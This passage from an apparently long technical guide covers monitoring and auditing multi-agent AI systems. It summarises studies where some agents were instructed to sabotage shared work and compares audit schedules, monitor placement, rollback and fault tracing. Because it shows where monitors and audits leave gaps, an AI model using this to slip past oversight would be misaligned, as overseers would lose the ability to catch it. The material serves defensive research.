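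The guarantee also covers only average harm over a fixed list of faults. Suppose an attacker can strike through either E or F. A monitor at E or F would stop every attack through that agent, while a monitor at D would stop 10% of the attacks through each. An overseer who greedily improves the worst case would monitor D first, because monitoring only E or only F leaves the other open. With a budget for two monitors, the overseer could then stop only 10% of the attacks through one of the agents, although monitoring E and F would have stopped every attack. A better method is to set a target level of protection, add monitors until protection against every kind of attack reaches it, and search for the highest target that the budget allows.

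### Finding the source before paying for a patch

A monitor can block a bad refund even if no one knows where the mistake began, but a patch only helps if it is applied to the system at fault. *AgentSoV* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) adapts a method that factories use to trace defects along a production line. It fits a model of how variation passes from one stage of an agent run to the next, then looks for the stage whose disturbance best explains the later abnormalities. The method found the faulty step in 37.5% of failed runs on a tool-use benchmark and 39.3% on Magentic-One, a system with an orchestrator and several workers. Picking a step at random would have found it in 12% and 14%, and GPT-5.5, reading the whole record at once, found it in 16.5% and 31.5%.

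Yu and colleagues had more success in a simpler test. After they disabled one agent, their model identified it 77% of the time, while picking the agent whose behaviour had changed most was right 43% of the time. The two tests used different tasks, so their success rates aren't directly comparable, but tracing a naturally occurring fault is likely to be harder than finding a deliberately disabled agent.

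Sometimes a failure starts outside the agents. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* examined a public set of 58 failed Magentic-One runs. In 25 of them, a model provider's content filter stopped the orchestrator, and the surrounding software then issued a final answer that no agent had written. In 21 of those 25, the labels supplied with the data named an agent other than the orchestrator as the source of the failure. Patching the agents named in those labels would have left the software fault in place.

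Monitors can help trace faults, but the best places for tracing may differ from the best places for blocking. At the ledger, a refund that went wrong at A may look the same as one that went wrong at E. Comparing A's output with E's would distinguish them. Zhang and colleagues selected the outputs that best distinguished possible sources. In Magentic-One, watching 10% of the stages located faults as well as watching all of them, but the tool-use benchmark needed wider coverage. In a third benchmark, hiding the outputs of two of the agents made the source easier to find.

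### Which tool to try first

The table below is a starting point, which the overseer should check against local costs. A service is replaceable only if the substitute avoids the fault. For example, F can't replace E when the mistakes come from D. If a service's expected harm still exceeds its value after every affordable measure, the overseer should stop the service regardless of the table.

| Harm and source | Replaceable service | Irreplaceable service |
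|---|---|---|
| Reversible harm, known source | Move the work to a safer substitute, unless a patch is cheaper | Patch the source and correct the remaining errors afterwards |
| Reversible harm, unknown source | Monitor the end of the route and swap out suspects one at a time | Monitor the end of the route, undo the damage, and trace the source before patching |
| Irreversible harm, known source | Shut down the source at once, move its work, and patch it before it returns | Check actions before they happen, patch the source, and block the most dangerous actions |
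| Irreversible harm, unknown source | Stop the agents that act, and give the work to people who start from the original requests | Check every action before it happens, with human approval for the most costly |

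## Scheduling audits inside a running multi-agent system

The monitors in the seven-system example stayed in one place and read everything that passed. When agents working on a task together exchange messages over many rounds, an overseer can also choose new points to check before each round. To choose them, the overseer can use a map of the agents' outputs and how they depend on each other.

### Turning a task into a graph of outputs

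Each message, tool result or draft becomes a node in a graph, with a link from every earlier output it used. An agent that speaks in three rounds appears as three nodes. The graph has no loops, even when the agents keep replying to each other, because an output can depend only on earlier ones.

An auditor, usually another language model, receives one output and the material that led to it. It reads back along every branch until it reaches another audited output, so it can catch a corrupted agent even if none of that agent's outputs were selected for audit. A schedule that audits 40% of outputs calls an auditor only for those outputs, but the auditors may also read most of the rest.

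Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *BRA-Audit*, built a scheduler that works in five steps:

1. Weight each output by the number of rounds since its agent's last audit, times the number of outputs it can affect, including itself.
2. For each output, add up the weights of everything unchecked that leads to it, along with its own weight. The sum over all outputs is the unchecked exposure.
3. Choose audit points by greedy search, each time taking the output whose audit would lower that sum the most.
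4. Run the next round, auditing the selected points in order.
5. If an audit fails, block the output, roll back only the work it affected, and rerun and re-audit that part before continuing.

Suppose a retriever, an analyst, a writer and an editor work in a chain, and each had its last audit one round ago:

| Output of | Weight | Unchecked weight up to this point | Later outputs | Exposure an audit removes |
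|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retriever | 4 | 4 | 3 | 12 |
| Analyst | 3 | 7 | 2 | **14** |
| Writer | 2 | 9 | 1 | 9 |
| Editor | 1 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

The scheduler picks the analyst. If the writer's last audit was four rounds ago, its weight rises to 8, auditing it removes 15, and the scheduler picks the writer instead. Auditing the editor never scores above zero because no agent comes after the editor. BRA-Audit therefore has a separate rule that in the last round it always audits the agent producing the final result.

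The guarantee for greedy monitor placement does not apply to this score, because one audit can make another more valuable. If the retriever's output reaches the writer through two analysts, auditing one analyst leaves an unchecked route through the other until that analyst is audited too.

### Recovery and its cost

Wang and colleagues tested the scheduler on three benchmarks. In AgentsNet, groups of 4, 8 or 16 agents solve coordination problems such as electing a leader. BBH supplied 150 hard reasoning questions. The third benchmark was a research task in which agents developed ideas together. The researchers told a fifth of the agents to sabotage the work and ran each configuration three times. They measured resource use in tokens, the units of text that models read and write.

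| AgentsNet condition | How it checks | Score | Tokens (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | None | 0.816 | 26.7 |
| Attack | None | 0.441 | 39.5 |
| GuardAgent | Runs safety requirements as code | 0.574 | 42.8 |
| AuditAgent | Audits once a round | 0.714 | 48.4 |
| TrinityGuard | Uses monitors assigned in advance | 0.763 | 55.0 |
| BRA-Audit | Audits scheduled points | 0.821 | 54.5 |
| PeerGuard | Has agents inspect each other every round | 0.836 | 65.8 |
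| Debate | Has agents argue over answers | 0.866 | 76.1 |

BRA-Audit restored the score to its level without an attack, but used about twice as many tokens as a clean run. Part of that increase came from the attack, since audited runs used 38% more tokens than attacked runs with no audits. The main tables compare token use only under attack, so they don't show how much auditing would add when there is no attack.

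Results also varied by task, which the average doesn't show. Leader election recovered only to 0.519, compared with 0.593 without an attack. A task that paired up agents reached 0.792, above its score of 0.694 without an attack, possibly because auditors caught ordinary mistakes as well as sabotage. On BBH, BRA-Audit and TrinityGuard had the same accuracy, 0.860, at almost the same cost.

### More audits or better-placed audits

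The other two benchmarks show how much of the recovery depends on where the audits go:

| Outputs audited | BBH accuracy | BBH tokens (thousands) | Research score | Research tokens (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.393 | 6.8 | 0.377 | 29.1 |
| 20%, targeted | 0.760 | 6.9 | 0.757 | 33.2 |
| 40%, random | 0.820 | 8.0 | 0.821 | 37.4 |
| 40%, targeted | 0.860 | 8.2 | 0.902 | 38.5 |
| 60%, targeted | 0.873 | 9.6 | 0.906 | 42.9 |
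| 100% | 0.893 | 11.3 | 0.897 | 46.8 |

Most of the recovery comes from auditing at all rather than from targeting the audits. At 40%, random audits achieved 91% of the improvement from targeted audits on BBH and 85% on the research task. The gap on BBH is six questions out of 150, so another set of questions might give a different result. The gap on the research task is twice as large.

Random audits at 40% also beat targeted audits at 20% on both benchmarks, using 13% to 16% more tokens. Doubling the audits adds so few tokens because auditors catch faults earlier and agents redo less work. An overseer who audits 20% of outputs at random should probably double that rate before building a scheduler.

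Going from 40% to 100% is harder to justify. It raised BBH accuracy by 0.033 but used 38% more tokens and slightly lowered the research score. False alarms on clean runs also rose, from none at 20% to 4.7% of BBH runs and 6.0% of research runs at 40%, and to 12% and 16% at 100%.

### Time since the last audit

Wang and colleagues also removed each half of the weight in turn. The AgentsNet score fell from 0.821 to 0.758 without the time since the last audit, but only to 0.793 without the number of later outputs. Removing the time probably hurts more because a scheduler with no record of it keeps returning to the same well-placed agents, and a corrupted agent elsewhere can go unchecked for many rounds.

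The figure of 0.028 does not capture the network's full value, because the scheduler still uses the graph in steps 2 and 3, when it adds up what leads to each output. If every weight in the chain of four agents is 1, audits of the retriever, analyst, writer and editor remove 3, 4, 3 and 0 respectively, so the analyst still comes first. But an overseer without a good map can still record when each agent was last audited and rotate through them. The main tables do not include a test of rotation by itself.

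Neither half of the weight measures how likely an agent is to fail. An agent with a poor test record should move up the schedule even if its outputs affect few others, because the earlier rule multiplies an agent's own risk by its reach.

Some researchers train neural networks on records of agents' messages to estimate which agents are suspect. One such detector, G-Safeguard, needs labelled examples of attacks.

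*Privacy-Preserving Topology-Guided Safety for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Federated Graph Learning* (2026) proposes that operators train a shared detector by exchanging model updates while keeping their logs private, because each operator has few labelled attacks and the attacks differ.

### When position matters

*MAS-Shield* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) used a simpler rule, which was to add up each agent's degree, betweenness and closeness (which is higher when an agent can reach the others in fewer steps) and audit the 30% of agents with the highest totals. Kaixiang Wang led both projects, so their results are not independent.

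The main tests had six workers, one of them malicious. The table gives accuracy on common-sense questions, in percent:

| Network | No audit | Random agents | Top-scoring agents | All agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star | 68.7 | 85.7 | 90.8 | 91.1 |
| Tree | 65.3 | 86.4 | 89.3 | 90.2 |
| Chain | 67.9 | 87.7 | 90.6 | 91.0 |
| Cycle | 65.4 | 87.2 | 87.6 | 87.4 |
| Everyone linked | 68.8 | 90.1 | 90.1 | 90.4 |

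Targeting gained about 5 points on the star and 3 on the tree and the chain. It gained almost nothing on the other two networks, where every agent has the same position and therefore the same score. Even on the star, random auditing provided 77% of the recovery.

MAS-Shield also reduces false alarms. Three small models check each selected output, and if any of them flags it, a panel of stronger models decides by majority vote. The small models alone raised false alarms in 11% to 13% of clean cases, and the panel cut this to between 2% and 3%.

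Xie and colleagues' software breaks messages into single claims and blocks any that contradict confirmed ones. In its middle setting, it fully verifies uncertain claims only when they come from hubs, such as agents that summarise or make decisions. Across its settings, it kept a planted error out of the final result in at least 89% of runs.

### Early outputs or late ones

Evidence from a larger set of workflows conflicts with BRA-Audit's priority on auditing outputs that affect many others. In *Sherlock*, Ro, Qiu and colleagues (2025) planted faults at each step of more than 100 workflows and collected over 15,000 runs. Faults in the last step damaged the final answer most, followed by faults in the first. Later steps often corrected faults in middle steps. Steps with many inputs were more vulnerable, but the number of steps that directly used an output made little difference.

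The conflict is partly about what counts as harm. BRA-Audit counts every later output equally, however distant, while Ro and colleagues measured only the final answer. Suppose each link in the four-agent chain passes on half of a fault, and only the editor's output reaches a customer. One unit of fault then causes 1 unit of harm if it starts at the editor, 0.5 at the writer, 0.25 at the analyst and 0.125 at the retriever. These values rank the agents in the opposite order to BRA-Audit's weights. If each agent also sends emails or makes payments, faults that start early in the chain do more harm, and the order can change again.

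Ro and colleagues therefore check the last step first, then the first step, then the steps with the most inputs. With equal budgets, this rule beat both random and evenly spaced checks.

They also let later steps continue while a check runs, and roll those steps back if the check fails. This cut the average time to a verified answer by 22% to 49%, depending on the benchmark, but this approach suits only work the system can undo. *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (2026) warns that shared memory makes rollback much harder, since other agents may already have used a bad record.

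Waiting also lets errors spread. When Xie and colleagues corrected an error at the second step of a run, it had affected an average of one round of work, compared with 3.9 rounds when they corrected it at the sixth step.

Late corrections could make a group of agents less stable. *Delayed Verification in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Itkin, 2026) models agents that move towards their neighbours' beliefs while a checker subtracts a fraction of an error it saw earlier. If the checker's information is two rounds old, subtracting more than about 62% of the error can make the group swing from one mistake to the opposite one. A test with 400 factual questions was inconclusive about whether longer delays made real models' errors vary more.

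### Agents that copy and agents that check

Targeting had its largest advantage in a test where agents could rely only on each other. In *How Much Does Correctness Cost?*, Itkin (2026) ran 25 small language models on a network with a few large hubs. Six agents always gave the false answer, some always gave the true one, and the rest saw only their neighbours' votes. For the truth to win half the time, the group needed about 1.7 truthful agents at the best-connected positions, or about 7 at random positions. When the truthful agents were models that had to work out the answer from evidence and were right 89% of the time, it needed 3.8 and 10 respectively.

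With four truthful agents, good placement raised the chance of a correct result by 75 percentage points when the other agents could only copy, but it made no difference when they had full evidence of their own and could check. Giving agents access to the original documents may therefore be an alternative to placing auditors carefully.

Itkin also asked whether to use a few strong checkers or many smaller ones. On factual questions, accuracy rose from 86% for a model with 0.6 billion parameters to 94% for one with 1.7 billion, then hardly improved, which favours many small checkers. On predicting a program's output, models stayed near chance up to 1.7 billion parameters, so small checkers would be useless. A mediocre checker at a dominant hub is also risky because it spreads its mistakes to the other agents.

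### From 16 agents to thousands

Among the tests that report a group size, the largest comparison of targeted with random placement had 25 agents. MAS-Shield ran with up to 40, but those runs tested the whole defence, not just placement. *SAIGuard* (2026), which looks for abnormal patterns in agents' messages, used eight agents by default.

Nothing in the token figures suggests that auditing becomes impractical as groups grow. Audited AgentsNet runs used 4,700 tokens per agent with 4 agents and 6,400 with 16, but token use in clean runs grew at a similar rate, so auditing and attack together roughly doubled token use at all three sizes tested. That is too few sizes to project token use for thousands of agents.

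False alarms are a clearer problem. If every audit has the same small chance of a false alarm, a run with 100 times as many audits as BRA-Audit's 40% schedule would have at least one more than 99% of the time. A large system would roll something back in almost every run, so each rollback has to be small.

Random auditing probably looks better in these tests than it would in a large system with a small budget. Suppose an output affects nine later ones. If the overseer audits 40% of outputs at random, there is a 99.4% chance that at least one audit falls on those ten outputs and covers the original. If the overseer audits only 1%, the chance is 9.6%. Placement should matter more when audits are that scarce, but none of these experiments on agents used a budget that low.

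Theory gives some reason to expect regular checks to still work in long chains. *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (Anand and Singh, 2026) models a chain in which each step has a 10% chance of adding an error. Without checks, 41% of outputs are wrong after 5 steps and 93% after 25. If each step catches 20% of the errors it inherits, the share of wrong outputs levels off at 36%, however long the chain. Auditing a random 40% of steps with an auditor that catches half of inherited errors would have the same average effect. The model assumes that failures are independent, so it is weak evidence about thousands of agents that run on one model and share its blind spots.

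Larger groups may also divide into clusters. Itkin shows that when clusters barely communicate, each cluster that contains false agents needs enough truthful agents of its own. A single ranking of the whole network could put every auditor in the largest cluster and leave the others unchecked.

Researchers also disagree about whether more connections make a group safer. *ResMAS* (2026) tested 30 random networks and found that resilience generally rose with the number of agents and links. In *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* (2026), extra links made an error spread faster at first, and the total number of agents that adopted it rose as links per agent increased from two to four, then levelled off. *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (2025) reports that, on most network shapes, groups of seven could reach the right answer with six malicious members,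 even when malicious members held critical positions.

A link can carry a correction as well as an error, which may explain some of the disagreement. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) reports that a network with a spare direct route completed 53% of its tasks when messages between agents were disrupted, compared with about 3% for a chain or a hierarchy. The spare route helped mainly when it already carried the evidence that later agents needed. But about half of that network's remaining failures were silent, compared with less than a fifth in the other two, so an overseer who adds spare routes still needs to audit the results.

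## How much a better map is worth

Money spent on mapping every link could instead pay for auditing more systems, picked at random or with very little information. In the tests on small groups of AI agents, random audits achieved most of what targeted audits did. Research on social networks helps explain when to expect the same result elsewhere.

### Spreading information with a few extra seeds

A charity that wants to spread information can tell a few people, its *seeds*, and rely on them to pass it on. Choosing the best seeds takes a map of who talks to whom. In *Just a Few Seeds More*, Akbarpour, Malladi and Saberi (2025) asked how many extra seeds a charity would need if it chose them at random and wanted to do as well as with the best ones. In their model, each newly informed person has one chance to inform each neighbour, with a fixed probability of success. Across many types of random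 network, either random seeds reach more people than the best seeds once a few extra are added, or even the best seeds reach few people. In the simplest networks, which case holds depends on whether each person informs more than one neighbour on average.

In a 2018 draft of the paper, Akbarpour and colleagues give an example with 1,000 people who each inform 1.5 neighbours on average. Seven random seeds reach at least 95% as many people as five seeds chosen by a planner who knows in advance which conversations will succeed. No real planner could know that, so the comparison favours targeting. If each person informs two neighbours on average, 20 seeds chosen with the same foresight reach at most 5% more people than 23 random ones.

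Random seeds do well because most of the spread happens inside one large connected group. In the first example, that group contains about 58% of the people, and informing any member eventually informs the rest. If seven seeds are chosen at random, all of them miss the group only about twice in 1,000 attempts. Once one seed lands there, extra seeds can add only the small groups outside it, even if they are chosen perfectly.

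Hubs change this less than one might expect, because a hub has many neighbours who can inform it. Suppose a hub is linked to many people who have no other links, and each conversation succeeds half the time. Seeding the hub informs half of them. A single random seed is unlikely to be the hub, so it has to inform the hub first and does about half as well. With five random seeds, there is a 97% chance that at least one informs the hub.

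The draft's proofs cover networks with and without hubs, clustered networks and one-way links. In simulations on Indian village networks, 11 random seeds did nearly as well as 10 central ones, although it took eight random seeds to match five central ones. In a Facebook network of nearly 4,000 people, 10 random seeds reached more people than 11 central ones. Central people tend to belong to the same well-connected core, so seeding many of them is partly redundant.

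Random seeds compare less well with central ones when information has to arrive quickly. In the village simulations, random seeding needed 3 to 13 extra seeds to match central seeding within one or two rounds. Random seeds also do badly if people believe something only after hearing it from several neighbours, since two random seeds rarely share a neighbour. Agents that follow the majority may behave like this. In Itkin's test of agents that could only copy, truthful agents helped much less at random positions than at the best-connected ones.

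An overseer has a similar problem when sending out a correction or security warning for agents to pass on. Audits, patches and shutdowns have the opposite aim.

### Starting a spread and stopping one

In the network of 1,000 people, seven random seeds were enough to start a large spread. Preventing a large spread by protecting people at random would take more than 333 people, because protecting a share g of the population lowers the average number of people each person informs from 1.5 to 1.5(1 − g), which is below 1 only when g is above a third. Prevention takes more people because a single successful seed inside the large group starts a spread, while stopping it requires closing enough routes to break the group up.

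The difference is even larger with a single hub. Protecting the hub stops any spread between the others, while protecting 100 random people out of 1,000 still lets the hub reach the other 900. Akbarpour and colleagues use a similar example to warn that their result does not carry over to vaccination.

Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani (2002), in *Immunization of complex networks*, simulated infections that nodes could catch repeatedly. Protected nodes could neither catch the infection nor pass it on. The table shows what share of nodes needed protection before the infection died out:

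| Network | Protecting random nodes | Protecting the best-connected nodes |
|---|---|---|
| Nodes have similar numbers of links | 38.5% | About the same |
| A few nodes are large hubs | Close to 100% in very large networks | 16% |

On a real map of the Internet with 6,313 nodes, protecting a random 25% of the nodes reduced infections by less than half. Targeted protection ended lasting outbreaks with far fewer nodes protected.

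Village networks also show that a map helps more with stopping spread than with causing it. *Friendship paradoxes in networks* (Lee and Jo, 2026) reviews a simulation on 75 Indian village networks in which vaccinating the best-connected 10% of people led to about two-thirds fewer infections than random vaccination. When the aim was to spread information in such villages, adding one random seed had worked nearly as well as using the map.

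A map helps less when systems have similar positions. In the two-team network of 11 agents, at β = 0.2, removing even the least effective pair of agents prevents 42.15 units of harm, slightly more than the 41.67 from removing the router, the best single target. An overseer who can have either a map and one removal or two removals without a map should choose the two removals, provided the firm can spare both agents.

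The immunisation figures also understate how useful random choice is to most overseers, because they measure what it takes to end a spread completely. An overseer usually wants to reduce harm, and every patch to a faulty system does that, even if the system has few links.

### Looking up a neighbour

*Efficient Immunization Strategies for Computer Networks and Populations* (Cohen, Havlin and ben-Avraham, 2003) proposes finding hubs without a map by picking random nodes and protecting a random neighbour of each. In networks dominated by hubs, this lowers the share of nodes that need protection from almost 100% to about 25%.

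The method works because a node with 50 links is 50 times as likely to be at the end of a random link as a node with one. According to Lee and Jo, the expected number of links at a node reached this way is the network's average plus the variance divided by the average. If every node has the same number of links, the variance is zero and the method has no advantage.

The overseer may need many lookups, because different nodes often lead to the same hub. In one network that Cohen and colleagues analysed, the number of lookups was 81% of the number of nodes. Looking up more than one neighbour of each node cut this to about 40%.

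If links run one way, the overseer should check a system that feeds the random pick. This tends to find systems that feed many others and so have high reach, whereas following the output tends to find systems with high exposure. In the firm with five agents, checking a random agent prevents 1.4 units of harm on average. But B, C, D and E all take their facts from A, so an overseer who checks a random agent's supplier, or the agent itself if it has no supplier, always checks A and prevents 3 units.

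Lee and Jo describe a simulated epidemic among 2,029 people, with ten vaccinations a day. Infections peaked at 437 with no vaccination, 174 with random vaccination, 62 when random neighbours received the vaccine, and 16 when hubs did. Neighbour sampling therefore provided most of the benefit of a full map. In another simulation in their review, it did better than targeting from the map once the map was missing more than half its nodes.

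The method works better when it chooses neighbours with strong links rather than any neighbour, according to *Epidemic processes in complex networks* (2014). *Improving immunization strategies* (Gallos, Liljeros and colleagues, 2007) describes another method based on local information that was practically as effective as full targeting. Lee and Jo report that tracing cases back to whoever infected them finds hubs even more reliably. On one real contact network, tracing back cut the peak of a simulated epidemic by about 50%, compared with about 15% for a control group. An overseer could do the same by following each incident upstream and checking the system that passed on the fault.

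Neighbour sampling is poor at finding bridges between groups. In the network of 11 agents, it selects the router only 7.3% of the time, less often than a random pick (9.1%). This is because only the four gateways connect to the router, and each gateway has four other neighbours. Removing an agent chosen by neighbour sampling prevents 36.67 units of harm on average, compared with 36.27 for a random removal.

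### Counting links without measuring them

Counting a system's links takes less work than measuring how strong they are, because configuration files often list the links. However, allocating the budget by link count can prevent less harm than ignoring the network. One example is the hub with four leaves, with β at 0.3, squared costs and a budget of 1. Cutting each system's own risk in proportion to its number of links gives the hub 80% of the money and prevents 4.89 units of harm, while equal cuts prevent 5.17.

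A better rule is to make each cut proportional to

1 + β × number of outgoing links

The rule keeps just the first two terms of the sum over routes and needs only a rough value of β. For the hub and leaves, it happens to give exactly the best split. It works less well when much of the harm travels further than one link.

### Planning for the average network

An overseer may know roughly how often one type of agent uses another without knowing which individual agents are connected. Brown and Patange (2020), in *Targeted Intervention in Random Graphs*, studied this situation using the model from Galeotti and colleagues. They replaced the matrix of links with a matrix of the probability of each link, then divided the budget according to its first eigenvector. They proved that this is close to the best plan for almost every network that the probabilities could produce, under these conditions:

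- Links form independently of each other.
- Links run both ways, and spillovers are complements weak enough to give a finite total.
- The network is dense and does not split into nearly separate clusters.
- The budget is large.

The proof guarantees little to an overseer who wants to reduce harm. Even in a favourable case, the budget that Brown and Patange prove sufficient is more than 256 times the cost of removing every system's own risk. Their simulations are more useful. On 20 networks of Indian village households, dividing the budget in proportion to link counts did almost as well as using the first eigenvector of the real network. Sorting households into groups and using the average links between groups did worse than both. In simulated networks with hubs, equal spending did much worse than using link counts or the eigenvector, unless spillovers were weak.

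Link counts worked well in the villages but badly for the hub and leaves. According to the theory, counts match the first eigenvector if the chance of a link depends only on how well connected its two ends are. The star doesn't meet this condition because its leaves link only to the hub. Counts can also mislead when agents belong to teams. The overseer then needs the share of possible links that exist within each team and between each pair of teams, which it can estimate by checking a sample of pairs of agents.

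Suppose a firm has 10 research agents and 90 writers, each with an own risk of 1. Each writer has a 20% chance of taking facts from any given research agent, and β is 0.3. A research agent feeds 18 writers on average, so its average reach is 1 + 0.3 × 18 = 6.4. A writer's reach is 1. With squared costs and a budget of 1, the overseer prevents these amounts of harm:

| Information used | Writers choose research agents independently | Every writer uses the same two |
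|---|---|---|
| None (equal cuts) | 15.4 | 15.4 |
| Average links between the two types | 22.4 | 22.4 |
| Every link | 22.6 | 40.8 |

When writers choose their research agents independently, the full map increases the harm prevented by only about 1%, because every research agent ends up with a similar number of writers. But if a developer copied the same settings to all the writers, they would all use the same two of the ten research agents. The average number of links would be the same, yet the full map would nearly double the harm prevented. An overseer should check for shared templates and default settings before relying on averages.

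### Buying information in small amounts

An overseer doesn't have to choose between a full map and none. Eckles, Esfandiari and colleagues (2019), in *Seeding with Costly Network Information*, propose a method for spreading a product that learns about the network through small trials:

1. Start several trials, each from a random person, and record everyone the product reaches.
2. Choose the person who appears in the most trials as the first seed.
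3. Run more trials, ignore those that reached a seed already chosen, and pick the next seed in the same way.

On a Facebook network of 41,536 people, about 200 trials were enough to choose seeds that did as well as those chosen using the whole network. Eckles and colleagues set a cost of 10 per seed and 1 per trial, with revenue of 0.1 for each person reached. Of the plans with 2, 4 or 10 seeds, the most profitable used 4 seeds and 44 trials, so slightly more than half of the spending went on information. These results depend on the network. A few trials will probably miss a small connected group hidden among many isolated people.

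The method needs a change before an overseer can use it on one-way links. People who appear in many trials are easy to reach, and with two-way links they can also reach many others. With one-way links, the same procedure would select the systems that are easiest to reach, whether or not they can reach many others. Eckles and colleagues note that the trials would have to run backwards, which is hard to arrange among people.

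An overseer of AI agents can use logs to decide where to place monitors. The overseer can take a random sample of harmful outputs, trace each one back through all the earlier outputs it used, and select the system that appears in the most traces. The overseer can then set those traces aside and repeat the count to find the next system. This method doesn't identify where to place patches, since a trace doesn't show where the fault began.

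### What a map may cost

If a random patch prevents a units of harm on average and a well-targeted patch prevents t, mapping can take up to this share of the budget before random patching becomes the better choice:

1 − a/t

The formula assumes that every patch costs the same and that the overseer doesn't run out of good targets.

Suppose a company runs 20 separate copies of the five-agent firm. It has 100 agents and 140 units of harm a week. A complete patch costs $1,000, and half a patch costs half as much. As before, a patch prevents 3 units at a hub, 1 at any other agent and 1.4 on average, so mapping can take up to 53% of a small budget:

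| Total budget | Harm prevented by random patches | Most that a map may cost |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 14 | $5,300 |
| $20,000 | 28 | $10,700 |
| $40,000 | 56 | $21,300 |
| $60,000 | 84 | $16,000 |
| $80,000 | 112 | $8,000 |
| $100,000 | 140 | $0 |

With a budget of $20,000, a map costing $10,700 leaves enough for 9.3 patches, which prevent 28 units if they all go to hubs. The map is worth most at a budget of about $43,000. With more than that, the overseer can patch all the hubs and spend the rest on other agents, which are all equally worth patching. With $100,000, the overseer can patch everything and doesn't need a map.

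Using marked errors to measure the links would take 100 runs for each agent plus 100 clean runs, or 10,100 in total. At $1 a run, this would be barely worth paying for on a $20,000 budget.

But a map improves less on neighbour sampling than on random patching. If it costs $100 to look up where an agent gets its facts, the overseer can expect to spend about $3,500 on lookups and the other $16,500 on patching hubs. A full map would lead to the same hubs, so it would be worth buying only if it cost less than $3,500. At $1 a run, the marked errors would cost nearly three times that.

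A map is worth more if the overseer can use it repeatedly. If new faults appear every quarter but the links stay the same for a year, the overseer can spread the cost of the map over four rounds of patching.

The formula also applies to testing how much harm each agent causes on its own. Suppose 100 agents have no links, ten of them cause 10 units of harm each, and the rest cause 1 each. Replacing a random agent with a safe one prevents 1.9 units on average, while replacing one of the worst prevents 10. Testing is then worth up to 81% of the budget, as long as the remaining money can replace no more than ten agents. Since AI models differ so much in how often they cheat, some overseers may gain more from testing agents than from mapping their links.

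These calculations assume that the map is accurate. *Non-robustness of diffusion estimates on networks with measurement error* (Chandrasekhar, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, 2024) shows that forecasts of how far something spreads through a network can be far too low even when only a tiny share of the links is missing. An overseer who pays extra for an almost complete map may choose better targets and still badly underestimate how far a fault will spread.

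## Choosing targets when the map may be wrong

An overseer may work from a map with many mistakes and still choose the right system, or from an almost perfect map and choose the wrong one. Much depends on the kind of error, because each kind upsets different scores:

| Error in the map | Example | Scores that suffer most |
|---|---|---|
| Missing systems | A forgotten tool server | Eigenvector centrality |
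| Missing or false links | An agent's unrecorded access to a database | Betweenness |
| Wrong spillover strength | β recorded as 0.1 when it is 0.2 | Reach, exposure, Bonacich centrality, intercentrality |
| Out-of-date map | Agents that have since changed suppliers | Probably betweenness, since old links are false and new ones are missing |

### How errors change a ranking

Researchers usually study these errors by taking a known network, deleting or adding parts at random, and comparing the new ranking with the old one. A standard study, *On the robustness of centrality measures under conditions of imperfect data*, did this with random networks and found that accuracy falls smoothly and predictably as errors increase. Rankings in other networks can be more sensitive to errors. *On Rich Clubs of Path-Based Centralities in Networks* (2018) deleted between 1% and 8% of links. The top 50 nodes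 remained stable under small deletions when the most central nodes formed a closely connected club, but otherwise even a small deletion changed the top 50 substantially.

Shvydun (2025) ran the broadest recent test, in *Centrality in complex networks under incomplete data*, comparing 16 scores on 113 networks, with 1,000 altered versions of each network for every type and level of error. The test measured how well each score's ranking held up, using a rank correlation that equals 1 if every pair of nodes keeps its order and 0 if as many pairs switch as stay. With 30% of links deleted, degree still had an average correlation of at least 0.78, so at least about 89% of pairs kept their order on average. Betweenness did much worse, because deleting one link can reroute many shortest paths. Adding links changed the rankings about as much as deleting them.

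Errors in link strength mattered less. When Shvydun changed link weights by up to 30%, the average correlation stayed at 0.89 or higher for every score tested. This suggests that overseers should find out which links exist before measuring each one precisely, although only five of the networks had weights. Most of the networks had fewer than 100 nodes, 44% described characters in films, and none had one-way links. The study did not test reach or intercentrality.

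Missing systems are harder to deal with because their links disappear too. *Influence of measurement errors on networks* (Martin and Niemeyer, 2019) found that degree and PageRank were the most robust measures on four real networks and eigenvector centrality the least. One network recorded the social ties of 62 dolphins, 12 of which held more than half of the total eigenvector centrality. If 30% of the dolphins are missing at random, the map is about as likely to lack six of those 12 as to lack only one. When the missing dolphins held more than 30% of the total centrality, the ranking of the others barely resembled the original.

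According to *The impact of partially missing communities on the reliability of centrality measures* (2017), rankings are usually more reliable when the missing nodes belong to one community than when they are scattered. Betweenness is an exception in networks with a few large hubs. Rankings from a map that omits a whole department may therefore be fairly reliable for the remaining systems, but the overseer can't select any system in the missing department.

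A score can be stable without being useful. Degree does well in all these tests, but for the hub with four leaves, dividing the budget according to link count prevented less harm than equal cuts.

Degree and betweenness also don't depend on β, but an error in β can greatly change the scores that do. For the 11 agents in two teams, total harm is 19.6 units at β = 0.1 and 91.7 at β = 0.2. If the two values are equally likely, the average is 55.6, but an overseer who used the midpoint, 0.15, would forecast only 32.2. It is better to calculate harm for each possible value and then average the results.

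A correct map becomes less accurate as systems change. If 5% of links change each month, about 26% of the recorded links will be false after six months. If the total number of links stays the same, the map will also be missing an equal number of new links. On Moltbook, where the hubs changed from day to day, a map would have gone out of date much sooner.

### Planning for the worst case

In *Robust Intervention in Networks*, Jeong, Lim and Shin (2025) study a planner who divides resources among agents and wants each agent's outcome to be close to a target. The planner knows the average effect of resources at agent j on the outcome of agent i, and the standard deviation of that effect, v_ij, but not how the errors in different effects are correlated. An imaginary opponent, called Nature, chooses the correlations that do the most damage.

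If x_j is the amount given to agent j, the variance of agent i's outcome is

Σ_j Σ_k x_j x_k Cov_i(j, k)

where Cov_i(j, k) is the covariance between the errors in j's and k's effects on i. Nature can't change the variances, and no covariance can be larger in size than v_ij v_ik. The greatest damage comes from making every term in the sum positive and as large as possible. If the planner gives resources to both j and k, Nature makes their effects overshoot or fall short together. If the planner gives to one and takes from the other, Nature makes the errors move in opposite directions. Any other choice would let some of the errors cancel out. The worst case therefore lines up with the planner's own allocation, and the variance becomes

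(Σ_j v_ij |x_j|)²

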